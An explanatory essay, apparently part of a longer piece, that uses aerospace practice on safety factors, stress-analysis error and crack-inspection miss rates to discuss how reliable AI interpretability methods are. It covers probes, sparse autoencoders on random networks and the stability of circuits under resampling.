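Suppose the engineer overlooked a bending force, so that every fitting of this design breaks at a load 25% lower than calculated. A typical one would break at 61 kN, and one made of metal at the A-basis strength would break at 56 kN. The true margin would be −0.19. The fittings would still carry their limit load of 40 kN, so the fleet could fly for years without anyone noticing. An absence of failures in service is therefore weak evidence that a stress analysis is accurate.

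If the manufacturer tested the fitting properly, the 1.15 factor would no longer apply. The required load would drop to 60 kN and the margin would rise to 0.24. Alternatively, the designer could reduce the minimum cross-section from 158 to 137 square millimetres, saving 13% of the metal there. On a part made in large numbers, that might easily pay for the test.

### A factor that depends on a probability

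One newer rule does tie the factor of safety to a probability. Section 25.302, which the FAA (2024) adopted in August 2024, covers systems that affect structural loads. For example, a load alleviation system can move control surfaces to reduce wing bending in a gust. If the system fails, the same gust loads the wing more heavily. The FAA had already imposed similar requirements on individual aircraft types for more than twenty years.

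The manufacturer first works out the loads at the moment when the system fails. If P, the probability of that failure per flight hour, is above 10⁻⁵, the factor of safety on those loads stays at 1.5. Between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ it falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

factor = 1.25 + 0.0625 × (log₁₀P + 9)

A different line applies to the rest of the flight. Here the manufacturer multiplies P by T, the average number of hours that the aircraft spends in the failed state, to get Q, the probability of being in that state. The factor is 1.5 when Q is 1 and falls to 1.0 when Q is 10⁻⁵, below which it stays at 1.0:

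factor = 1.0 + 0.1 × (log₁₀Q + 5)

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 flight hours and the aircraft then spends an average of ten hours in that state. P is 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the factor at the moment of failure is 1.5. Q is 10⁻³, so the factor for continued flight is 1.2, and because this is below 1.25, the crew must have an indication of the failure. If the system failed only once in ten million hours, the factors would be 1.375 and 1.0. If P is above 10⁻³ per hour, the manufacturer has to use 1.5 throughout, whatever Q is.

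A lower factor is reasonable here because a rare system failure must be followed by another rare event, a gust or manoeuvre close to the worst the aircraft is expected to meet. But P is the probability that a system fails, not that the wing breaks or the stress analysis is wrong. The FAA first proposed keeping 1.5 at the moment of failure for all values of P. It switched to the sliding scale to match the European rule, arguing that the same formulas had given satisfactory safety on earlier aircraft. It didn't derive the end points of the two lines from a target rate of structural failure.

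### When a calculation is enough

The main protection against errors in stress analysis is a restriction on when manufacturers can rely on it alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure*, a manufacturer may do so only for the kind of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". For anything else, it has to run tests at loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to its limit and ultimate loads. The manufacturer also has to check its load calculations against measurements in flight unless it can show that its method of calculating them is reliable.

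The regulations do not define "reliable" by an error rate. When the FAA revised the rule in 2014, a commenter suggested replacing the word with "dependable and conservative". The FAA declined because the word had been in the rule since 1965 and was clear enough. Another commenter worried that a manufacturer could test to 10% of the limit load and claim compliance. The FAA replied that tests normally have to reach the ultimate load, although it may accept a lower load when earlier tests of relevant structures support the analysis.

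The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), which is non-binding guidance, treats standard formulas as reliable for simple structures with a well-defined load path, as long as the engineer understands the formulas' limits. The results are often conservative. For complex structures, engineers use finite element models, which divide a part into many small pieces and calculate the forces between them. The FAA considers these models reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them.

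How much new testing a structure needs depends on how closely it resembles one already tested. If designers thicken some parts and enlarge some fasteners because an aircraft has become heavier, the original tests may be enough. If they change the spacing of the wing ribs, they may need some further tests. A structure with a new layout or new materials normally needs tests to both limit and ultimate load. Under a comparable rule for interpretability, researchers would accept a probe's result only on models similar to those where the probe had been checked against known answers, and someone would have to decide what counts as similar.

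A pass on its own is weak statistical evidence. If the only airframe tested survives its ultimate load, we can say with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of such airframes would. Raising that 5% to 90% would take 29 passes in 29 tests. An airframe test is stronger evidence than the pass alone, partly because strength doesn't vary much between well-made airframes and partly because engineers measure strains all over the structure and compare them with the predictions.

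The FAA wants manufacturers to investigate any disagreement between test and analysis, even if the structure reaches its ultimate load. If it breaks below that load, as an Airbus A380 wing did in 2006 at about 1.45 times the limit load, the need for further tests depends on how well the engineers understand the failure.

The strain comparison also catches errors in the analysis that passing the test would not reveal. Suppose a designer sizes a fitting to carry exactly 60 kN at the A-basis strength of 437 MPa. Most specimens of the alloy are stronger than that, so a typical fitting would break at about 66 kN if the analysis were right. The analysis could therefore overstate the strength by almost 10% and a typical fitting would still pass a test at 60 kN.

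This is why the rules require a higher test load, to allow for variation in the material, when a manufacturer relies on tests alone for a flight part that is the only path for its load. For metals, the FAA accepts a factor of 1.15 in place of a detailed analysis. The fitting factor is also 1.15 but serves a different purpose. In the aluminium example, if a fitting survives 69 kN, a copy made of 437 MPa metal would survive 60 kN, unless the metal in the tested fitting was stronger than about 503 MPa. Only about one fitting in nineteen would be that strong.

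### Buying out of a test

Some spacecraft engineers have tried to avoid testing by using a larger factor. Zipay and colleagues found engineers treating an ultimate factor of 2.0 as enough to justify flying untested structure, and traced how the habit spread. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, the Air Force needed to modify payloads that had already passed ultimate load tests, and engineers agreed to certify the modifications by analysis with a factor of 2.0. The International Space Station programme later permitted 2.0 for some untested structures designed mainly for loads in orbit, and the number gradually became a rule of thumb.

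Skylab used a factor of 3.0 for its untested launch shroud, and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recommends 2.6. The recommendations would probably differ less if anyone had measured the error in stress analysis of untested structures.

Zipay and colleagues call the practice unacceptable. Raising the factor from 1.4 to 2.0 lets a structure survive its normal required load even if it is 30% weaker than calculated. That margin is generous for an ordinary error, but it might not be nearly enough if the analyst has misunderstood which parts carry the load or if the material is brittle. NASA's requirements for the Constellation programme, later passed on to the Orion spacecraft, state that no "analysis-only" factor exists and that engineers must decide case by case whether to certify a structure without a test.

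An airliner manufacturer can use an untested fitting if it allows an extra 15%, the fitting factor of 1.15, but it must still show that its analysis is reliable for that kind of structure.

### A multiplier based on measured prediction error

Thin-walled cylinders, such as rocket tanks, are a case in which engineers have measured how wrong a calculation is and turned the result into a multiplier. When something compresses a thin cylinder along its length, the wall can buckle long before the metal reaches its breaking stress. Classical theory predicts the buckling stress of a perfect cylinder:

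buckling stress ≈ 0.605 × E × t ÷ r

E is the stiffness of the metal, t is the wall thickness and r is the radius. In tests, real cylinders buckled at much lower stresses than the formula predicts, often at less than half, mainly because tiny dents and departures from a perfect circle have a large effect on when a thin wall buckles.

NASA's 1968 monograph SP-8007, *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders*, therefore tells designers to multiply the theoretical stress by a knockdown factor, γ. Its formula follows the lower edge of most of the test results:

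γ = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = √(r/t) ÷ 16

For an aluminium cylinder with a radius of one metre, a wall 2 mm thick and a stiffness of 70,000 MPa, the ratio r/t is 500, so the theoretical buckling stress is about 85 MPa. φ is 1.40 and γ is 0.32, which reduces the design stress to 27 MPa. The design load is therefore 340 kN, compared with a theoretical buckling load of 1,060 kN.

The correction grows as the wall gets thinner. At r/t = 100, γ is 0.58, and at r/t = 1,000 it is 0.22. A single factor of 2.0 would be more than enough for the first cylinder and far too little for the second.

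This is the closest thing in structural engineering to a measured error rate for a method of analysis, since it comes from comparing many predictions with the loads at which real structures failed. It is still weaker than an A-basis value, because a curve along the lower edge of a scatter of points has no stated probability or confidence. The points also came from whatever cylinders laboratories had built, many of them small, and the imperfections in those cylinders may differ from those in a modern rocket tank. NASA has since tested much larger cylinders made by current methods, partly because it suspected that the old factors were making rockets heavier than necessary.

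### How much safety each measure adds

Zipay and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to show how the factor of safety affects reliability. They assume that loads follow a bell curve, that the limit load lies a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean, and that every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is at three standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking load at 4.5, and the chance of a load exceeding that is about 1 in 290,000.

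That probability depends almost entirely on where the limit load falls, so the factor of 1.5 alone does not determine it. If the limit load is at two standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 gives a failure probability of about 1 in 740. At four, it gives 1 in a billion.

The model also leaves out analysis error, because every structure in it is at least as strong as calculated. The table below includes this error and gives the chance that a load breaks the structure, with the limit load still at three standard deviations.

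| Factor of safety | Strength as calculated | 10% weaker than calculated | 20% weaker than calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 740 |
| 1.4 | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 1.3 million |

With a factor of 1.5, an unnoticed error of 10% makes failure between seven and eight times as likely. An error of 20% makes it nearly fifty times as likely, a higher risk than with an accurate analysis and a factor of 1.25. The absolute figures mean little, because real loads don't follow this curve exactly and most structures are stronger than the model assumes.

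In 2004, Kale, Acar, Haftka and Stroud built a fuller model to find out why airliners so rarely fail structurally. The model included both errors and natural variation, and they used it to calculate the effect of three protections: the 1.5 safety factor, conservative strength values, and certification tests.

They found that certification tests help most when the factor of safety is low and most of the uncertainty comes from errors rather than variation. An error in the analysis affects every aircraft of a type, so testing one aircraft can reveal it, whereas variation affects each aircraft differently. If an overlooked force makes every wing 25% too weak, a single test to ultimate load will very probably expose the problem. If one wing in a hundred has a badly drilled hole, there is a 99% chance that the tested wing won't have it.

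Acar, Kale and Haftka found that certification tests improved calculated safety more than a higher factor of safety did, and that even a small reduction in errors improved it more than the tests did. They used simplified models and had to assume how large analysis errors usually are. Manufacturers could measure this, because they compare predictions with test results on every new aircraft, but the rules don't require them to publish the comparisons.

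## Inspection trials on known cracks: how aerospace measures a miss rate

Aerospace engineers have measured errors in crack inspection far more directly than errors in stress analysis. They can grow cracks in test pieces, give the pieces to inspectors and count how many cracks the inspectors miss. They need that count because a missed crack keeps growing under repeated loads until somebody finds it or the part breaks.

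The US Air Force plans its inspections around the longest crack that could have escaped the last one. Engineers predict how fast that crack would grow and schedule the next inspection at half the time it would need to reach a critical size, as Berens and Hovey (1981), in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization*, explain. (NDE stands for non-destructive evaluation, which means examining a part without damaging it.)

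Suppose a crack in a wing skin doubles in length every 2,000 flights, and the skin fails when the crack reaches 80 mm. If the longest crack an inspector could overlook is 20 mm, it would take 4,000 flights to reach 80 mm, so the next inspection is due after half that, 2,000 flights. Suppose the engineers instead used the smallest crack that any inspector had ever found, say 2.5 mm. They would expect 10,000 flights of growth and schedule the inspection after 5,000. An overlooked 20 mm crack would break the skin 1,000 flights before that inspection.

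No inspection method finds every crack above some useful length, so nobody can state with certainty the longest crack an inspection could miss. Engineers instead use the length at which inspectors find at least 90% of cracks, stated with 95% confidence. They call this criterion 90/95, and a B-basis strength value uses the same percentages.

### Running a trial

A trial's result applies to real inspections only if the trial closely resembles them. According to the Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations*, the specimens should match the real structure in material and shape, and their cracks should be as close as possible to those that occur in service. For example, notches cut with electric sparks are a poor substitute for surface fatigue cracks in eddy current inspection, which uses a coil to induce currents in the metal and detects disturbances in those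 currents.

The cracks should range from those inspectors almost never find to those they almost always find. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, suggest using cracks with a 3% to a 97% chance of detection, because cracks outside that range add little information. The usual minimum is 60 cracks if the inspector reports only whether a crack is present, or 40 if the instrument also records signal strength.

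The organisers mix uncracked places in with the cracked ones and don't tell the inspectors which are which. Each inspector gets the specimens in a different random order, with labels that don't reveal the cracks. Working conditions, including the time allowed and the inspector's posture, should be realistic, since someone with unlimited time at a laboratory bench may find more cracks than someone crouching in a wing. If the result is meant to describe a whole facility, the organisers choose inspectors at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to how many such inspections they do.

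For each crack, the organisers record a hit or a miss. After the inspections they usually cut the specimens open to measure the cracks, because errors in the sizes would distort the results. They then fit a curve for the probability of detection (POD) of a crack of length a. A common choice is:

POD(a) = e^(α + β ln a) ÷ (1 + e^(α + β ln a))

The numbers α and β set the position and steepness of the curve. For any pair of values, the formula gives the probability of each hit and miss in the trial. A computer multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole set of results, and searches for the α and β that make it highest.

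For one set of Air Force inspections, Berens and Hovey used α = −2.9 and β = 1.7, with lengths in millimetres. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Crack length (mm) | Probability of detection | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 85% |
| 5 | 46% | 54% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% |
| 40 | 97% | 3% |

The best estimate of the length at which inspectors find 90% of cracks is therefore 20 mm. Another trial, with different cracks and inspectors, would give a somewhat different curve. To allow for this, analysts calculate an upper 95% confidence limit on that length, called a90/95. They use an upper limit because overestimating the length is safer than underestimating it, as it leads to more frequent inspections.

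The allowance can make a90/95 much longer than the true 90% length. Berens and Hovey simulated repeated trials of an inspection whose true 90% length was 25.4 mm. Half of the trials gave an a90/95 longer than 71 mm, and a tenth gave one longer than 380 mm. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a small error in the probability produces a large error in the length. Berens and Hovey concluded that any such single figure had limited practical use for evaluating inspection systems, but a90/95 became the customary measure.

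The chance that a dangerous crack remains after an inspection depends on the cracks in the structure as well as the inspectors' ability to find them, so an engineer can't calculate it from a90/95 alone, however accurate. Berens and Hovey applied the same detection curve, the one in the table, to two imaginary populations of cracks. An inspection had a 2% chance of leaving behind a crack longer than 25 mm when the median length was 25.4 mm, and practically no chance when the median was 12.7 mm.

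### Twenty-nine hits in twenty-nine

The Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve, according to the Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*. NASA also accepts a demonstration at a single crack size. The inspector examines 29 cracks of that size, along with some uncracked places, and passes by finding all 29. An inspector who finds only 90% of such cracks would pass less than 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic that gives a B-basis value from 29 specimens.

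An inspector who misses one crack may examine 17 more and pass with 45 hits out of 46. This second chance weakens the test slightly. Someone whose true detection rate is exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing at the first attempt and a 2.5% chance of passing after one miss, or about 7% in total.

Even good inspectors often fail to find all 29 cracks. One who finds 97.6% of cracks of the chosen size has only an even chance of a perfect score, and one who finds 99.5% will still miss at least one crack about one time in seven. A perfect score also can't show that an inspector is better than 90/95, according to the Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design's *POD Analysis*, and it doesn't show how quickly detection falls off for smaller cracks. An engineer who later wants to know how many 10 mm cracks remain in a fleet needs a curve of detection probability against crack size.

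The single-size test avoids a weakness of the curve, whose accuracy depends on the formula used for it. A pass with 29 cracks of 20 mm is evidence about 20 mm cracks whatever the shape of the curve. However, it is difficult to make 29 cracks of nearly the same size.

### False alarms

An inspector could pass any detection test by reporting a crack everywhere. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, give this as one reason to measure false alarms, known to inspectors as false calls. They also cite the cost of extra analyses, unnecessary repairs and scrapped parts. NASA's standard requires every demonstration to establish the false alarm rate but sets no maximum. The guidebook leaves the limit to each programme and its responsible NASA authority, and uses 1% with 95% confidence as an example.

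If inspectors report only hits and misses, they must check 299 uncracked places without a false alarm to meet that example, the same number as for an A-basis value when no bell curve is assumed. The guidebook covers only methods that record signal strength, which need far fewer uncracked places. An engineer measures the signal at 40 or more of them and uses the average and scatter to estimate the level that only 1% of such places would exceed. The alarm threshold must be above that level but low enough to catch 90% of cracks of the target size. If no threshold does both, the inspector cannot claim to detect cracks of that size reliably at that false alarm rate.

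For trials with many inspectors, Parker and colleagues recommended a looser limit in 2023, a false alarm rate of at most 1% with only 50% confidence. For hit-or-miss methods, they asked for at least 60 uncracked places and no false alarms. By the simplest calculation, 60 is slightly too few, because reaching 50% confidence in the 1% limit takes 69 places. Sixty places without a false alarm show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 5%.

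### Have Cracks, Will Travel

From 1974 to 1978, the aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia ran a programme that tested Air Force inspectors where they worked, according to Singh (2014), in *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift*. It became known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel". Lockheed's staff took sections of retired aircraft and other fatigue-damaged structures to Air Force bases and depots. Inspectors at every site received the same recorded briefing, then examined the structures using their standard methods. After the tour, the researchers took the structures apart to find and measure the cracks.

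The programme produced about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks. Inspectors used two or three methods on each crack, and as many as 107 inspectors examined the same crack. The two Air Force examples above, with 90% lengths of about 20 and 25 mm, come from curves fitted to these results. Both lengths are far greater than those of the smallest cracks inspectors found. The Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design credits the programme with showing that the Air Force needed more reliable inspections.

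The results also showed that length is only a rough guide to whether inspectors will find a crack. Dozens of people had examined each crack, so the researchers could estimate its detection probability separately, and some cracks of almost equal length had very different probabilities. Berens and Hovey therefore treat each point on the POD curve as the average detection probability for all cracks of that length.

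This matters when engineers count on a second inspection to catch what the first one missed. Berens and Hovey give an example of five equally common types of crack, all the same length, with detection probabilities of 65%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 95%. Two independent inspections would miss 5% of these cracks. Using the average detection probability of 80% gives 4% (20% of 20%), which is too low because the cracks that escape the first inspection are mostly the ones that are hard to find. A wider spread between types would make the gap larger.

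The 22,000 inspections give much less information than inspections of 22,000 different cracks would, because repeated inspections of one crack improve the estimate for that crack but not the estimate of how much cracks differ from each other. Materials laboratories have the same problem when they test many specimens from a few batches.

Analysts disagreed about how to calculate a confidence limit from these data. Lockheed's team drew a limit meant to cover the detection probabilities of individual cracks, and for one wing structure it fell well below every measured point. Berens and Hovey argued that the limit should apply to the average probability, which put it much higher. Both groups labelled their curves 95% confidence, so an engineer could have got two quite different crack lengths from the same inspections.

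### NASA's standard flaw sizes

NASA publishes standard flaw sizes for common inspection methods. Certified inspectors may skip a demonstration of their own if engineers assume that the part already contains a crack of the standard size. People at NASA generally believed that 95% of qualified inspectors would achieve 90/95 at these sizes. Engineers use the standard sizes in most fracture analyses for human spaceflight.

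*A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) traced the sizes mainly to a 1973 report by C. R. Bishop, an engineer at the Space Shuttle contractor Rockwell. Bishop's trial used 420 fatigue cracks in 164 flat aluminium panels and four inspection methods, with five to seven inspectors for each method. It was one of the first studies to examine how much inspectors differ, but the survey found problems with both the specimens and the analysis.

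The manufacturers had chemically etched all the cracked panels before the inspections, which made many cracks visible to the naked eye. NASA requires etching before penetrant inspection, in which a fluorescent dye seeps into surface cracks. It doesn't require etching before radiography (X-ray inspection), although etching makes cracks much easier to find with that method too. A trial of an AI interpretability tool could go wrong in the same way if the planted behaviours were easier to find than natural ones. Bishop's trial also had no uncracked panels, so nobody could calculate a false alarm rate.

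The analysis made inspectors look better than they were. Bishop had few cracks of any one size, so he started with the largest and kept adding smaller ones as long as the whole group met the 90/95 requirement. He then credited the inspector with the smallest crack in the group. Suppose an inspector found the 95 largest cracks but only three of the next eight. That makes 98 hits out of 103, just enough for 90/95, so the inspector would get credit for a size at which they missed most cracks.

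For one eddy current inspector, the group included cracks from 0.43 to 4.5 mm deep. Bishop's method gave that inspector an a90/95 of 0.43 mm, while a fitted curve gave 0.81 mm. For nine of the 24 inspectors, no group met the requirement, so Bishop extrapolated, using a method the reviewers couldn't fully reproduce.

The reviewers fitted modern curves to the original hits and misses. The table compares their and Bishop's estimates of the crack size at which 95% of inspectors should achieve 90/95.

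| Method | Measure of size | Bishop, 1973 | Reanalysis, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography | Depth as a share of thickness | 70% | 83% |
| Ultrasonic | Crack area | 4.6 mm² | 11.9 mm² |
| Eddy current | Depth | 0.97 mm | 1.45 mm |
| Penetrant | Crack area | 6.2 mm² | 5.6 mm² |

Penetrant is the exception only because Bishop made an arithmetic mistake. While calculating how much the inspectors varied, he took the square root of a number ten times too large. Without that mistake, his method would have given 2.6 mm², less than half the reanalysed size. The mistake almost exactly cancelled the error in his method, and the result went into NASA's standard.

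Later documents were based less closely on the data. The Shuttle's engineers chose a smaller size for penetrant inspection of long, shallow cracks after noticing 33 cracks that seven inspectors had found in 230 of 231 attempts. Parker and colleagues suspect that those cracks were unusually wide open because of how the manufacturers had made them. Many other entries in the standard, including most for cracks at edges and holes, came from engineering judgement, and the reviewers found no trials to support them.

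The review estimated what share of inspectors would achieve 90/95 at the surface-crack sizes in the 2019 edition of the standard. For penetrant inspection of short, deep cracks, the share was 95%, as people had believed. It was about 50% for radiography, 42% to 45% for ultrasonic inspection, and 17% for eddy current inspection of long, shallow cracks. NASA's rules never specified what share of inspectors had to reach 90/95, so NASA had not broken them.

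The new figures aren't final either. The reviewers left out one penetrant inspector and one eddy current inspector whose results were much worse than the others'. The excluded penetrant inspector had an a90/95 of 46 mm², compared with 1.2 to 5.0 mm² for the other six, and including it would have more than tripled the average. Leaving it out may be right if something went wrong with the paperwork, but it is generous when the aim is to cover 95% of inspectors. On the other hand, the 17% figure may be too pessimistic, because it comes from only four inspectors and a curve that ignores crack shape. Some equipment has also improved since 1973.

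NASA programmes used the standard sizes for nearly fifty years without any known failure attributable to them. As with stress analysis, this is weak evidence that the sizes were right, because a failure would require a part to contain a large crack, an inspector to miss it, and the crack to grow to a critical size in service. The Shuttle programme also left a margin by accepting a part inspected to the standard size only if its calculated life was more than four times the life it needed.

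For the next edition of the standard, Parker and colleagues proposed that each new trial have at least ten inspectors and report every inspector's a90/95 and false alarm rate. NASA could correct the old sizes without repeating the trial because Bishop's report listed the dimensions of all 420 cracks and whether each inspector had found them. If he had published only the final sizes, measuring their error would have required making and inspecting hundreds of new cracks.

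## Random networks and resampled data: how often interpretability findings are false or unstable

To measure false alarms, crack inspectors need metal that they know has no cracks. Interpretability researchers can make something similar by replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers. The resulting network has learned nothing, so any report that it has learned a skill is false. Researchers can also repeat an analysis on slightly different data, or with different settings, to see whether the finding changes. Neither experiment requires knowing how the trained model works.

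### A probe on a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for their number. If each of 10,000 spots has a one in 1,000 chance of looking active through noise alone, about ten of them will.

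Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, got a similar result from BERT, an older language model often used in research. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

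Unlike the salmon's brain, which held no information about the photographs, the random network's activations do hold information about the reviews, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. A sentence containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's accuracy is therefore real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes whether a review is positive. Someone using a probe to look for deception could make the same mistake if the probe responds to words in the conversation rather than to anything the model has computed.

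### Comparison with twenty random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose a test to prevent such mistakes. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it, then counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

A small p means that a random network would rarely score as well as the trained one. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. A single copy that matches the trained network raises p to 2/21, or 0.095, so the trained network must outscore all 20 to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

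The researchers tried this on probes for sentiment, using 1,000 review sentences and 20 randomised copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies, and the measured effects were much smaller than when probes were compared with guessing.

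In a third experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, but probes on the trained model's last layers still predicted clearly better than probes on the randomised copies, so the trained layers had added to it.

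BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a test with only 20 copies is weak. The standard version of BERT has twelve layers, so keeping the chance of any false finding among them to at most 5% would, by the simplest correction, require a p-value of about 0.004 for each layer. Reaching that takes at least 239 copies.

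Researchers could also use random networks to measure the false alarm rate of a whole method, including the researcher's decision about what to report. If someone applied a method to 59 random networks and reported no mechanism in any of them, they could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate on such networks was below 5%. Crack inspectors calculate false alarm rates from uncracked specimens in the same way.

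The rate would apply only to random networks, though, and those are easy cases, like flat sheets without bolt holes for an aircraft inspector. A trained model that lacks one mechanism still has thousands of others that could confuse a method. Méloux and colleagues call avoiding false findings on random networks "a very low bar". Random networks also can't be used to measure a miss rate, because they contain no learned mechanisms.

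### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers usually score a language model's explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether random networks would get lower scores than trained ones.

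They used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions: the model before training, a version with all its weights randomised, and a version with all but its trained embeddings randomised. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector in place of every token, so that no word had a consistent representation. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

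Across model sizes and layers, the scores for the trained and random versions were much closer to each other than to the control's. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

The random and trained models had different kinds of features. In one random version of the largest model, a feature was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". In another, a feature was active on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and the language model explained it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The trained model had features for broader ideas, including one for economic development. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, while most features in the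 random versions stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

Several people made a similar point in an online forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One argued that random networks score well because "activates on this token" is an easy explanation to write and to check. The same commenter noted that Anthropic tried a random network in 2023 and found many single-token features, and others its researchers could not interpret. This is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders, but it also implies that the average score can't distinguish a learned concept from a repeated word.

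In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder but not the language model. Each autoencoder feature has a direction, the pattern it adds to the rebuilt activations. In some versions they fixed these directions at random, and in others they let training move them only a limited distance from a random start. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's answers.

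These comparisons are less damaging to autoencoders than they look. In the version that matched full training on editing, the directions could still move quite far. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so a direction of length 1 could gain a learned part of length up to 0.6. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

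The results for picking out concepts are more worrying, because random directions that were kept completely fixed did about as well as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features. With more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance, just as some spots in the salmon's brain matched the photographs.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two setups, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not a rejection of autoencoders.

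Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that explanation scores depend on how researchers set up the scoring, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of autoencoder tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

### Repeating a circuit search on resampled data

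A circuit search averages the estimated effect of each connection, or edge, over many prompts before choosing which edges to keep. The circuit therefore depends on which prompts the researcher uses.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits vary for this reason, using three small language models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) and three simple tasks. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In the verb task, it must choose a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and in the year task, it must give a year later than one in the prompt.

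The researchers made 100 new datasets for each experiment by bootstrap resampling. This means drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They ran the whole search on each dataset and compared every pair of circuits using the Jaccard index:

J = number of edges in both circuits ÷ number of edges in at least one of them

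Identical circuits have an index of 1, and circuits with no edges in common have an index of 0. For two circuits of 20 edges each that share s edges, J = s ÷ (40 − s):

| Edges shared | Edges in at least one circuit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 22 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 26 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 37 | 0.08 |

The average index under bootstrap resampling was 0.56. Two 20-edge circuits with that index share 14 or 15 edges, so repeating the search for a published circuit on resampled prompts would typically miss five or six of its edges. This overlap is still far better than chance, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and two random sets of 20 would almost never share even one.

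The average also hides large differences between models and tasks:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The perfect score seems to come from a circuit with only one edge. The other seven figures average 0.50. The Llama models did worse than GPT-2 small, which is discouraging because the models people most want to audit are far larger than any of these.

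Circuits were more stable when the researchers changed the prompts in other ways. The average index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing experiment left out the verb task. For the five model-task combinations it covered, the bootstrap average was only 0.43.

This gap is odd, because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. The circuits also differed in circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole model. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, it was 66% with bootstrap samples and 15% with new datasets. The original and new datasets may therefore have differed in size or content, so it would be risky to conclude that rewording a prompt matters less than resampling.

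Part of the instability arises because an edge's effect varies between prompts. When the researchers calculated effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was typically about half the mean. With the faster approximation that most searches use, it often exceeded the mean. In the earlier aluminium example, the standard deviation was 2.9% of the mean.

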